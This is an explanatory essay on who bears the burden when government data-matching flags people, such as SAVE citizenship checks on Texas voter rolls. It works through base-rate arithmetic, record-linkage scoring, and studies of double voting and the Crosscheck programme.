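# Who bears the burden when automated data-matching flags a person as anomalous

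## What an automated flag is and what it means to bear the burden of one

Government agencies use computers to check their records for people who may be ineligible to vote, to receive a benefit or to stay in the country. When someone looks ineligible, dishonest or wrongly recorded, the system puts a mark, called an automated flag, on that person's record. Officials sometimes investigate whether the flag is right, but often the flagged person has to show that it is wrong.

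In 2025 Texas ran its list of more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), the Department of Homeland Security's system for checking immigration status and citizenship. The search flagged 2,724 people as potential noncitizens, including 84 in Denton County, north of Dallas. One of the 84 was Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and became a US citizen years ago. When asked about having to prove her citizenship, she told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, "I really have no idea why I had to prove it." The two outlets reported in February 2026 that she and 11 others flagged in the county had proved that they were citizens.

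### Five steps from record to correction

Checks on voters, on benefit claimants and on immigrants differ a good deal in their data and their law, but they share a sequence.

1. Agencies collect records. Texas had its voter roll; the federal government had Social Security and immigration files, some of them out of date.
2. A computer compares the records with each other, or scores them. States can look voters up in SAVE by name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number.
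3. The system raises a flag on some of the records.
4. An agency notifies the flagged person, or acts against them. A step that harms the person, such as removal from a roll, suspension of a benefit or a demand for repayment, is an adverse action.
5. Somebody corrects the mistake, if there was one and if anybody notices it.

Much of the burden depends on what officials do after a person is flagged and before they send a letter. Missouri acted almost at once, telling county officials to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while the state checked the results. The list of potential noncitizens in St. Louis County then shrank from 691 names to 133.

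Texas left the flagged voters on the rolls at first and had the counties investigate. Most of the counties in touch with their state association simply sent letters. The state already had better evidence on some of these people, because its Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences, keeps copies of the citizenship documents people show it. The secretary of state's office did not check those files before it sent out the lists in the autumn of 2025. According to The Texas Tribune, the office asked the department on 4 May 2026 to check the names, and the department finished on 16 June. At the end of July, the state told counties to reinstate the voters whose citizenship the files confirmed, without requiring those voters to do anything further.

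The check took six weeks but began six months after the flags went out. By mid-September the state had confirmed that 578 of the flagged voters, about a fifth of the original list, were citizens (Contreras, 2026, *Texas announces noncitizen voting charges, investigations*). Checking first would have spared some citizens the letter. Such a check is usually called independent verification when the agency makes it before any adverse action and against a source other than the match itself.

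### Matches, rules and scores

Agencies flag people using several methods, often in combination. Data matching means comparing records from two or more databases to find people who appear in more than one, or facts about the same person that disagree. An example is a search for names that appear on both the federal payroll and a list of welfare recipients.

The US government's first major computer matching programme was reportedly Project Match in 1977, which compared payroll records with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare programme of the time (Ortiz, 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, Congressional Research Service). In 1984 Congress required states to run income and eligibility checks of this kind in several benefit programmes.

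Officials knew from the beginning that a match proves little. Jacobson (1977), in *Project Match*, a memo to federal personnel directors, reported that the first run, in Washington, DC, had produced over 1,700 "raw matches". Staff were to review every name for eligibility before taking any action, and Jacobson expected that many of the employees were entitled to their welfare benefits. On paper, at least, agencies would do the checking, with the employing agency supplying information about the employee and the local welfare office completing the review.

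A rule-based system flags a record when it meets a condition that people set in advance. A benefits agency might flag every recipient whose bank records show assets above a set amount. Rules can also prevent flags. The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* provides for a monthly comparison of the voter roll with driver's licence records, but it lets the state consider only documents that a voter presented after the current registration took effect. If someone showed a green card at the licence office, later became a citizen and then registered to vote, the old green card is not grounds for a flag, even though the two databases disagree.

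A risk score is a number from a statistical or machine-learned model that estimates how likely a case is to contain error or fraud. *An Improved Method for Detecting Erroneous Welfare Payments*, a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes formulas that scored welfare cases in Washington, DC, and ranked them by their potential for error. The city began using one of these formulas in May 1977 so that its staff could spend their time on the cases most likely to be wrong. Triage is the automated sorting of cases to decide which get attention, delay or investigation.

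The type of flag affects what the flagged person can disprove. Someone flagged because of a bad match can show that the record belongs to another person or is out of date. Someone flagged by a rule can show that its condition does not hold, for example because their savings were below the limit. Someone with a high risk score has no such definite claim to disprove, because the score estimates how their case resembles other cases and need not rest on any single fact about their own.

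### Errors in both directions

Minotti's flag was a false positive, a flag on someone who does not have the condition the check is meant to find. The opposite error, a false negative, occurs when the check misses someone who does have the condition, such as a noncitizen on the voter roll. An agency that flags people on weaker evidence will usually get fewer false negatives and more false positives.

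False positives are easier to count because some of the people flagged write back, but the count is still incomplete. Staff in Denton County got clear answers on 26 of their 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens. The other 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. The county learned little about the remaining 58. At least 14% of the flags were therefore wrong. Frank Phillips, the county's election director, said, "My gut feeling is more of these are citizens than not." He may be right, but failing to answer a letter is poor evidence of whether someone is a citizen.

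The base rate, which is how common the condition is among everyone checked, also matters. For noncitizens on voter rolls, it appears to be very low. At least seven states, with about 35 million registered voters in total, have published results from SAVE. Their searches flagged roughly 4,200 people, or about 0.01%, including those flagged by mistake. When a condition is this rare, even a tiny error rate among the millions of eligible people can account for a large share of the flags.

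### Why agencies use such systems anyway

Nobody could check 18 million voters by hand. Most states require only a declaration of citizenship under penalty of perjury at registration, not proof, so the local registrar typically has no document to consult. Until 2025 SAVE was little help because election officials had to pay for each search, run searches one at a time and supply an immigration number that registration forms do not ask for. The federal government has since made bulk searches free, and the Supreme Court has allowed use of the revamped system for now, according to *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database* (Associated Press, 2026).

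Matching also finds real errors and fraud. Time magazine reported that a pilot for Project Match, which covered 6,000 federal employees in Washington, produced 216 hits. More than half of these pointed to a wrong payment, since 77 people had no right to welfare and 39 more were receiving too much. GAO auditors named recipients' unreported or under-reported wages as one of the main causes of overpayment in need-based programmes. On the day Texas confirmed the 578 citizens, the state also said it had referred 117 cases of potential noncitizen voting for investigation, and prosecutors announced charges against seven people.

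Officials can also defend these checks as a duty. The Texas secretary of state's office described its use of SAVE as part of a "constitutional and statutory duty" to see that only eligible citizens take part in elections. Kaleb Breaux, who runs elections in neighbouring Collin County, acknowledged to KERA News (2025) that few voters had been flagged but said, "I do see the importance of having well-maintained voter rolls". Benefit agencies have a similar obligation to taxpayers.

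Whether matching pays for itself is less certain. A GAO review estimated that it saved millions of dollars, but also reported critics' view that the full monetary costs might exceed the benefits. Both sides counted the cost of performing the match, but neither counted the time a citizen spends looking for a birth certificate.

### Three senses of burden

"Bearing the burden" of a flag can mean having a legal duty to prove something, risking a loss by default, or taking on the trouble and expense of sorting the matter out.

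Lawyers divide the legal burden in two, as the New York State Unified Court System's *What is burden of proof?* explains. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point or lose on it. *Persuasion and Production* (2011), from a handbook on administrative law, describes the burden of persuasion as the duty to convince the fact-finder of one's own view of the facts. Whoever has the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

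The default outcome is what happens to a flagged person if nobody does anything more. It need not match the legal burden, as the Texas code's provision on ordinary eligibility investigations shows. Suppose a registrar has reason to doubt that two voters are eligible, though both are in fact citizens, and writes to each. The first replies that she became a citizen in 2012. The registrar must consider her reply and may cancel her registration only after determining that she is not eligible. If the registrar remains unsure, the voter stays on the roll. In effect, the registrar has the burden of persuasion, though the code does not use that phrase. The second voter is away for six weeks and never sees the letter. After 30 days without a reply, the registrar must cancel his registration, even though the evidence against him is no stronger than the evidence against her and nobody has determined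 whether he is a citizen.

A stricter provision of the same code applies to voters whom a court has excused from jury service because of their citizenship status, among others. These voters must send in a passport, birth certificate, naturalization certificate or other accepted proof within 30 days, and an explanation without a document is not enough. This puts the burden of production on the voter, and the default outcome is again cancellation.

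Many cancellations result from defaults of this kind. In 2024, Texas counties cancelled 187 voter registrations over citizenship, according to the Texas Secretary of State. In 63 cases the recorded reason was that the voter was not a citizen, and in the other 124 it was that the voter had not answered the notice.

Under the same code, a voter who objects to a cancellation by filing a signed request for a hearing gets the registration back immediately and keeps it until the registrar decides the challenge. This rule is generous, but it helps only people who know they have lost their registration, and the registrar has up to 30 days after a cancellation to send them notice.

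People bear a practical burden even when the law is on their side and they win. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old voter in Denton County who came from South Africa at the age of eight and became a citizen as a teenager, when his parents did. He received the county's letter in the autumn of 2025. He had a valid passport, but he did not want to email or post a copy and had not yet found time to go to the office. After 30 days the county cancelled his registration. He could restore it by showing the passport. Without one he would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalization certificate, and replacements cost money and take time to arrive. In a survey that the University of Maryland and the advocacy group VoteRiders commissioned, 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, had no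 easy access to documents proving their citizenship.

Flagged voters also have reason to be afraid. Falsely claiming citizenship when registering to vote is a crime, and the head of the federal office that runs SAVE has said that voters the system flags as noncitizens are also referred to the Department of Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation. A citizen who promptly answers the county's letter may settle the registration question and still not know whether a federal file remains open.

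Some local officials have tried to do the work themselves. Celia Israel, the voter registrar of Travis County, which includes Austin, spent weeks asking the state for access to its driver's licence records. She wanted officials to "do some more research before I burden a voter". In December 2025 she learned that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state.

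## How accurate systems produce many wrong flags

In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of how well SAVE identifies noncitizens on voter rolls. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged were citizens, as Stella (2026) reported in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*.

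In a million voters, that comes to 180 flags, about 40 of them on citizens. Almost all of the million are citizens, so the false positive rate (the share of citizens whom SAVE wrongly flags) is about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. Yet more than one flag in five is wrong, because SAVE flags so few people that 40 errors are a large share of the total.

These rates are easy to confuse. According to a subheading in Nissenbaum (2026), *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, SAVE wrongly flags "at least one in five voters", which would mean at least 200,000 wrong flags per million voters instead of 40. The opposite mistake is to conclude that, because SAVE wrongly flags only one citizen in 25,000, anyone it flags is almost certainly a noncitizen.

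The study's error figure comes from four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data, and these are not a random sample of the states that use SAVE. In *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, an article written while the project was still under way, Friedman and Orey (2026) reported that little was known about SAVE's accuracy or the work it created for officials. They counted 101 election offices in 29 states with agreements to use it for voter registration or list maintenance.

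### Calculating the share of wrong flags

Three quantities determine the share of flags that are wrong, which the formula below calls W:

- b is the base rate, here the share of voters checked who are noncitizens.
- d is the detection rate, the share of noncitizens whom the system flags.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of citizens whom the system flags.

Pick a voter at random. The chance that this voter is a noncitizen with a flag is d × b. The chance that the voter is a citizen with a flag is f × (1 − b), because 1 − b is the share of voters who are citizens. Every flag belongs to one group or the other, so the share of flags that are wrong is

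W = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the general rule for getting from the probability that a citizen is flagged to the probability that a flagged person is a citizen.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's figures put f at about 40 per million, if the 22% from the four jurisdictions holds for everyone SAVE checked. The remaining 140 flags per million equal the product db, but the figures are not enough to calculate d and b separately. Those 140 people might be all the noncitizens on the roll, or half of 280. Further checks of the flagged list would not show which, because the noncitizens SAVE missed are not on it.

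Suppose that SAVE detects 70% of noncitizens and that 200 of every million voters are noncitizens. For every million voters, it then flags 140 noncitizens and 40 citizens, so W, the share of flags that are wrong, is 40/180, or 22%.

### The effect of the base rate

The same system, with the same detection rate and false positive rate, could run on rolls with different numbers of noncitizens.

| Noncitizens per million voters | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
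|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 40 | 5% |
| 200 | 140 | 40 | 22% |
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 53% |
| 26 | 18 | 40 | 69% |

On a roll with fewer noncitizens, the same software produces about as many wrong flags, because the number of citizens is nearly the same. It produces fewer correct flags, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. A state that removes the noncitizens it finds and then repeats the check should therefore expect a higher share of wrong flags the second time, unless it keeps a record of the citizens it has already cleared.

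The bottom row is close to a real case. Friedman and Orey describe an April 2026 audit by Utah that found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million voter records, or about 26 per million. The 69% figure applies to Utah only if SAVE's error rates there match those in the example, and they may not.

*Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (FactCheck.org, 2026) describes an earlier review in Utah. Officials first compared the state's 2 million voters with driver's licence data, which left 71,314 people whose citizenship was unclear. They ran those people through SAVE, which left 8,836. Staff then reviewed their records and narrowed the list to 486 people, and the state wrote to all 486. In January 2026 officials announced that they had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted.

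Each check removed citizens and so raised the base rate of noncitizens among the people left. Suppose, generously, that all 52 of the confirmed and likely noncitizens from the April audit were already on the roll and remained flagged at every stage. They would be 0.07% of the 71,314, 0.6% of the 8,836 and 11% of the 486. On that assumption, about nine in ten of the letters still went to citizens, after two database checks and a human review. Without the staff review, Utah would have sent letters to 18 times as many people.

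Other kinds of list maintenance look for something much more common than noncitizenship. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) notes that voters move often, while audits find very few noncitizens on the rolls. If 10% of the voters on a roll have moved, and a check detects 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, about a fifth of its flags will be wrong. The share is roughly the same for SAVE, even though the mover check's false positive rate is 500 times as high. An error rate that an election office could tolerate when looking for movers would overwhelm it with wrong flags when looking for noncitizens.

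### Errors that unanswered letters hide

The center's 22% is probably a minimum. According to Stella, the center said the actual number of misidentified citizens is "likely higher". Officials usually discover an error only when they find a document or the flagged person sends one.

In Denton County, Texas, between 14% and 83% of the flags were wrong. Of the 84 voters flagged, 12 proved their citizenship, and the county could not settle the status of another 58. The lower figure counts only the 12 as wrongly flagged. The upper figure assumes that the 58 were all citizens too, which would make 70 of the flags wrong.

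Of the 26 people whose cases were resolved, 12 (46%) were citizens, but that share may not hold for all 84 voters because the citizens and noncitizens were identified in different ways. The citizens produced documents, which a noncitizen could not do, and this biases the 46% upward. The county found the 14 noncitizens in its own paperwork, because they had marked their status on their registration forms. If staff checked all 84 voters' forms, then none of the remaining 58 had marked themselves as noncitizens, which makes them more likely to be citizens and biases the 46% downward. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

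The Texas figures also show how much the measured error rate depends on how thoroughly officials check the flags. When The Texas Tribune and ProPublica surveyed the counties with flagged voters, 97 of them had either checked driver's licence records or sent notices. In those counties, a little more than 5% of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens, and the outlets identified at least 87 such voters across the state. After the state searched the licence department's files itself, the count rose to 578, or 21% of the voters SAVE had originally flagged. That figure still leaves out any flagged citizen who never showed the department proof of citizenship.

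Counts for a single county can disagree too. The Texas Tribune found 11 proven citizens among the 97 voters flagged in Travis County. The Washington Times (2026) put the number at 65, attributing it to the county, which had filed an objection with the Department of Homeland Security. Neither report explains the difference. At least 11% of the county's flags were wrong by the first count, and at least 67% by the second.

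An agency can truthfully report a tiny false positive rate for a check in which every flag is wrong. SAVE flags 180 people per million voters. If all 180 were citizens, the false positive rate would still be only 0.018%.

### What the official figures measure

The federal government told the Supreme Court in September 2026 that the expanded SAVE had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to MPR News' *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). SAVE therefore flagged 0.044% of the voters it checked, a rate that would be the same whether all of the flagged voters were noncitizens or none were.

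The government's flag rate is more than double the 0.018% in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study. The two rates cover different sets of voters, which alone could explain the gap. The definition of a flag can also change the count substantially. Utah's count would be 8,836 if it included everyone SAVE could not clear, but 486 if it included only people who got a letter. A count based on St. Louis County's revised list of 133 names would miss the 558 flags that Missouri had already withdrawn.

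The government also disputes that these flags are findings of noncitizenship. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), where the figure appears, maintains that SAVE "never definitively asserts that a person is not a U.S. citizen" and only reports that it could not confirm citizenship. On this view, a flag on a citizen is not strictly false, because SAVE did fail to confirm that person's status. But the same filing explains that SAVE then prompts the election office to contact the person for proof of citizenship. The distinction makes little difference to a voter who has to find a naturalization certificate. It matters more to the official who opens the list, who has a reason to keep looking if citizenship is only unconfirmed but a reason to stop if the flag is read as a finding of noncitizenship.

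A second official number looks more like a measure of accuracy. The Washington Times reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, gave Congress an accuracy rate of 98% for 2025, down from 99% the year before. The agency had also lowered its target from 99% to 97%. It blamed more complex cases and the loss of many experienced employees in government-wide buyouts. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that wants the government to do more to find noncitizen voters, told the paper, "I'm pretty happy with that for a government program."

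The 98% is not the share of voters SAVE gets right, since being wrong about 2% of 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million mistakes, about 45 times the total number of flags. It is not the share of flags that are right either, since then only about 573 of the 28,635 flags nationwide would be wrong, and Texas alone has confirmed 578 wrong ones.

The rate measures how often the agency's employees reach the right answer in manual checks, which they make when the databases do not confirm someone's claim to be a citizen. Many of those checks confirm that the person is a citizen, and each of these counts as a right answer. In an invented example, staff check 10,000 people, of whom 700 are noncitizens. They identify all 700 correctly but wrongly report 200 citizens as noncitizens, so their accuracy is 98%. However, 200 of the 900 people they flag as noncitizens, or 22%, are citizens. The agency's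 figure and the Bipartisan Policy Center's could therefore both be correct.

A rate for all voters would be even less informative. In the earlier example, with 200 noncitizens per million voters, SAVE wrongly flags 40 citizens and misses 60 noncitizens per million voters, so it is 99.99% accurate. A system that never flagged anybody would miss all 200 noncitizens and be 99.98% accurate.

The same arithmetic helps explain why officials disagree so sharply about SAVE. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports that Deidre Henderson, the Republican lieutenant governor who oversees Utah's elections, called it "notoriously inaccurate". She was talking about the people it flags. The Bipartisan Policy Center rated it poor as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but valuable as an initial screen, according to Nissenbaum. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that SAVE can confirm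 the citizenship of most voters but that its noncitizen results need careful vetting against additional information. This seems the right reading of the numbers. A screen that reduces a million records to 180 saves an election office a great deal of work, provided that the office then vets those 180.

### Why the errors fall on particular groups

The risk of a false positive averages one in 25,000, but it varies among citizens. The errors fall mainly on people whose citizenship changed after an agency first recorded it, or who never obtained an official record of it. A voter whose Social Security record has shown them as a citizen since birth runs almost no risk.

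According to The Washington Times, the agency's most common errors in manual checks involve two kinds of people. Some were born abroad as citizens but never got an official record of citizenship. Others came as children with permanent residence and became citizens automatically through a parent, but nobody updated their file, so a database may still list them as green card holders. Anthony Nel, whose registration Denton County cancelled, became a citizen through his parents. People who recently naturalised in their own right are also at particular risk.

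Suppose that one voter in ten is a naturalised citizen and that all 40 wrong flags per million fall on that group. Its members then face a risk of one in 2,500, ten times the average, while everyone else faces none. If the wrong flags all fall on a smaller group, say the one voter in a hundred with an out-of-date record, the risk for that group is one in 250, although the overall rate is still 0.004%.

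Concentration also complicates the obvious remedy of checking only people whom officials already have some reason to doubt, which should improve the list by raising the base rate. Missouri tried something similar. The Texas Tribune found from emails between state and federal officials that the state began by running about 6,000 voters through SAVE because it had some reason to think they might not be citizens. SAVE flagged more than 1,200 people in seven of the state's largest counties alone.

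Many of those flags were wrong. More than half of the 74 people on Boone County's list turned out to be citizens, including a man whom a member of the county clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalization ceremony. If St. Louis County's 691 names also came from the group of 6,000, as the sequence of events suggests, the 558 that the state later withdrew imply a false positive rate of at least 9% within the group. That is more than 2,000 times the rate for voters in general. Whatever led Missouri to doubt these voters' citizenship, perhaps an old immigration record, probably also made SAVE more likely to flag them. Selecting them therefore raised both b and f in the formula.

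### How to measure the error properly

The most direct way to find the share of wrong flags is to investigate every flag until the answer is clear. Maricopa County, Arizona, did this after Cyber Ninjas, a technology firm, compared voter records with commercial data in 2021 and alleged problems with 34,278 registrations. County staff reviewed them all and agreed with the firm on 37, according to an official who oversaw the work and later described it for the Cato Institute (2026). By the county's count, 99.9% of the flags were wrong. The county resolved every flag, so this is a single figure rather than a range like Denton's.

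Investigating a random sample would be enough for a national system. If researchers drew 400 flagged voters at random and found that 22% were citizens, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Random selection matters because the people who answer letters are not typical of those who receive them. It also lets researchers pool results from places that are too small to be informative alone. In Duval County, Texas, SAVE flagged three voters and all three were citizens, an alarming result for the county but one from which a clerk elsewhere can learn very little.

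Researchers would have to sample from SAVE's original flags, before anyone withdrew the obvious mistakes, and determine whether each person was a citizen on the date of the flag. They would then have to check licence files, passport and naturalization records and, if necessary, call or visit the person. They probably couldn't resolve a few cases. If 20 of the 400 remained unresolved, they could report a range five percentage points wide, compared with 69 points for Denton County.

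This would give W for SAVE as a whole, and a larger sample could give it separately for naturalised citizens and for citizens born abroad. It would not show how many noncitizens SAVE misses, which researchers can estimate only by also checking a random sample of voters whom SAVE did not flag. Because the base rate is low, that sample would have to be very large. In the running example there are about 60 missed noncitizens per million unflagged voters, so a sample of 10,000 would more often than not contain none. Finding none would be statistically compatible with as many as 300 per million, which is more than all the noncitizens in the example. To estimate the rate of 60 per million to within about half its value in either direction, researchers would have to check more than a quarter of a million people.

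A cheaper design would sample most heavily from groups where misses are most likely, such as unflagged voters whom a licence office once recorded as noncitizens, and more lightly from everyone else. Weighting each group by its share of the roll would then give estimates of d and b, which nobody can calculate from a list of flags.

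## Flags from matching names and dates of birth

SAVE's mistakes mainly affect people whose own records are out of date. A matching system can also mistakenly attach one person's record to somebody else. This happens most easily when two files share no identification number and the computer can compare only names and dates of birth.

According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, two women named Kathleen Sullivan with the same date of birth voted at opposite ends of New Jersey in 2004. It looked as if one woman had voted twice.

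### How a computer decides that two records are one person

Exact matching links two records only if certain fields are identical. It runs quickly and is easy to explain, but it doesn't match "Ann-Marie" with "Ann Marie". Approximate matching tolerates small differences, for example by scoring how similar two names are and treating them as the same if the score is high enough. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) also mentions partial comparisons, such as whether two records have the same month and year of birth.

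With either method, somebody has to decide how much each agreement is worth. Two records that share an unusual surname are more likely to belong to one person than two records that share a sex. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a way to weigh such evidence, and *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes theirs as the most widely used method of record linkage. It needs two probabilities for each field:

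- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, nicknames and changes of name keep it below 1.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

If the field agrees, the computer adds log(m/u) to the pair's score. If the field differs, the computer adds log[(1 − m)/(1 − u)], which is normally negative. In the version described in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020), a missing field adds nothing, and researchers estimate m and u by counting agreements among pairs they already know to be matches or non-matches.

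The values below are invented but plausible. The logarithms are base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 96% | 1 in 1,000 | +9.9 | −4.6 |
| First name | 96% | 1 in 200 | +7.6 | −4.6 |
| Date of birth | 99% | 1 in 20,000 | +14.3 | −6.6 |
| Middle initial | 90% | 8% | +3.5 | −3.2 |

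Suppose one state's voter roll lists Laura J. Bennett and another's lists Laura M. Bennett, both with the date of birth 14 March 1975. The score is 9.9 + 7.6 + 14.3 − 3.2 = 28.6, which means this pattern of agreement is about 400 million times as likely if the records belong to one woman as if they belong to two.

That evidence is inconclusive because the number of possible pairs is enormous. If one roll has 2 million voters and the other has 10 million, there are 20 trillion possible pairs. If 50,000 people are on both rolls, the odds against a randomly chosen pair belonging to the same person are 400 million to one. The evidence only cancels out those odds, so the chance that the two Laura Bennetts are the same person is about 50%.

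Whether the computer flags them depends on the threshold, the score above which it declares a match. The values in the table give these totals for the two rolls:

| Threshold | Genuine duplicates found | Duplicates missed | Pairs of different people matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41,100 | 8,900 | 400 | 1% |
| 28 | 45,600 | 4,400 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 22 | 47,300 | 2,700 | 84,600 | 64% |

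The Bennetts match at a threshold of 28 but not at 30. A threshold of 28 gives the same result as exact matching on first name, surname and date of birth. Lowering it to 22 also matches pairs whose first names differ, which adds another 1,700 duplicates and almost 80,000 more pairs of strangers.

Fellegi and Sunter's own procedure has two thresholds. The computer links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends those in between to a clerk. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, they proved that this rule sends the fewest pairs to clerks for any chosen rates of false and missed matches. With thresholds of 28 and 30, clerks would have about 9,200 pairs to examine, half of them genuine matches. An agency can avoid that work by using a single threshold, but then the Bennetts in either state may have to do the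 checking instead.

### The birthday problem

The example makes two assumptions that make the computer's matching look more reliable. It treats every surname as equally rare, although some are common. If one person in 100 had the surname Bennett, a match on it would be worth 6.6 points instead of 9.9, and the chance that the two records belonged to the same woman would fall from 50% to 9%. The example also treats the fields as independent, although first names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same first name tend to be of similar age.

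Both assumptions matter because the number of coincidental matches grows quickly with the size of the file. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing one.

A national list contains far more pairs. Among Americans recorded as voting in 2012, 39,583 were named Michael and born in 1970. If one in 100 of them had the surname Smith, there would be about 396 Michael Smiths, who would form about 78,000 pairs. Around 214 of those pairs would share a full date of birth by chance, and other names and birth years would add more.

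Incomplete dates of birth make false matches much more likely. If a state releases only the year of birth, an accidental agreement is about 365 times as likely as with the full date, and some states give only a 10- or 20-year age band. Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* describes a way to measure the effect. The researchers built a file of more than 150 million voters in which no two people shared a name and full date of birth, then removed part of the date and compared the file with itself. Any match between two different records was therefore false.

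### How many people vote twice

Officials who search these lists for double voting, a rare offence, have to rule out the common coincidence of two voters sharing a name and date of birth. The most extensive early attempt was *Seeing Double Voting* (2008), in which Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt examined New Jersey's 2004 election. They found 884 pairs of vote records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They then simulated how many such pairs chance would produce, drawing years of birth from the voters' actual ages and treating every day of the year as equally likely. They concluded that 300 to 500 people had voted twice, which implies that several hundred of the pairs were coincidences.

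In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues extended this approach to the whole country for the 2012 presidential election. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, they counted the pairs of vote records with the same birthday and subtracted the number they expected by chance. For example, if there were 230 matching pairs of Michael Smiths born in 1970 and they expected 214 by chance, about 16 would be double votes. The method estimates the total number of double votes but can't identify which pairs they are.

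Their model allowed for patterns in birthdays that McDonald and Levitt's did not. Fewer Americans are born at weekends, women called June tend to be born in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, their name day. The team also discarded records from seven states with unreliable data and every record with a birthday on the first of the month. Officials sometimes enter that date when they do not know the real one, and an improbably high 14% of the records had it.

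That left 104 million vote records, with 763,133 matching pairs. The researchers estimated that 21,724 of these, about one in 35, were double votes. Scaled up to the full electorate, this came to one double vote per 4,000 voters. McDonald and Levitt's method, applied to the same records, gave about 200,000 double votes, nearly ten times as many. Most of the difference came from changes in the popularity of names over time.

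Even the lower figure is probably too high, because some of the double votes were clerical errors. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Auditors compared electronic records with poll books in 47 Philadelphia precincts. The electronic file showed a vote for 1% of the registrations that had none in the poll book. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one double vote in 13,000, and an error rate of 1.3% could explain nearly all the apparent double votes. When the electronic file is wrong, the correct information is in a poll book at a local election office, sometimes in a different state from the official who raises the question. Jeter's case was harder to resolve because the mistake was in the poll book itself.

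### Crosscheck and the votes put at risk

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states, looked for people registered to vote in more than one member state. In 2012 it compared over 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million that had the same first name, last name and date of birth as a registration in another member state. The following year it advertised 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters".

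Iowa gave Goel and colleagues its 2012 list of 100,140 matched pairs, which showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people with the same name and birth date have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of also sharing those digits, so comparing the digits almost settles whether a pair is one person or two. But the states had both sets of digits for only 34,900 pairs, about a third of the list.

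| | Same last four digits | Different last four digits |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the earlier registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the later, or an undated one, used | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither used | 14,008 | 3,178 |

About three-quarters of these pairs were one person registered twice, so Crosscheck was fairly good at finding duplicate registrations. But it was very poor at finding double votes. Among the pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, 1,476 belonged to two different people and only seven (0.5%) to one person, close to the 0.6% that the researchers' statistical model had predicted for the same states.

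Indiana told its local registrars to cancel an Indiana registration if another state had a more recent one with the same name and date of birth, on the theory that people move and leave old registrations behind. But some people move back, and some states record the date a voter first registered while others record the date of the latest change. A voter who registers in Iowa, moves to Kansas and then returns may vote on an Iowa registration that looks older than the abandoned one in Kansas.

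If states had cancelled the earlier registration wherever the digits matched, they would have prevented at most seven double votes and put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk, or about 360 for each double vote. This ratio excludes cases of mistaken identity. If states had matched on names and birth dates alone, they could also have cancelled the registrations behind up to 3,154 votes by people who only shared a name and birth date with someone elsewhere, which would raise the ratio to roughly 800 to one.

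Goel and colleagues warn that the pairs with known digits are not a random sample and that double voting may be more common elsewhere. Even if it were ten times as common, dozens of legitimate votes would be at risk for each double vote prevented.

For a third of the Iowa list, both states already held the digits that could show whether a match was real. For the rest, at least one state lacked them, so an official would have had to look for other evidence or ask the voter. The voter also knew where they now lived, which neither state could reliably work out from its dates.

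### When one person looks like two

Crosscheck flagged people whose records matched, but other checks flag people whose records do not, and in those checks strict matching causes the harm. In the invented example, exact matching missed 9% of the people who really were on both rolls. Such misses protect voters when a match raises suspicion, but they harm applicants who need a match to register.

The Brennan Center reported that when New York City officials tried to match 15,000 voter registrations to the state's motor vehicle database in 2004, almost 20% failed to match because of typing errors alone.

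The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires states to check new registrants' details against driver's licence or Social Security records. Some states barred anyone who failed the check from registering, a policy critics called "no match, no vote". A federal judge blocked Washington State's version in 2006, and the Brennan Center and two other groups challenged Florida's in court before the 2008 elections.

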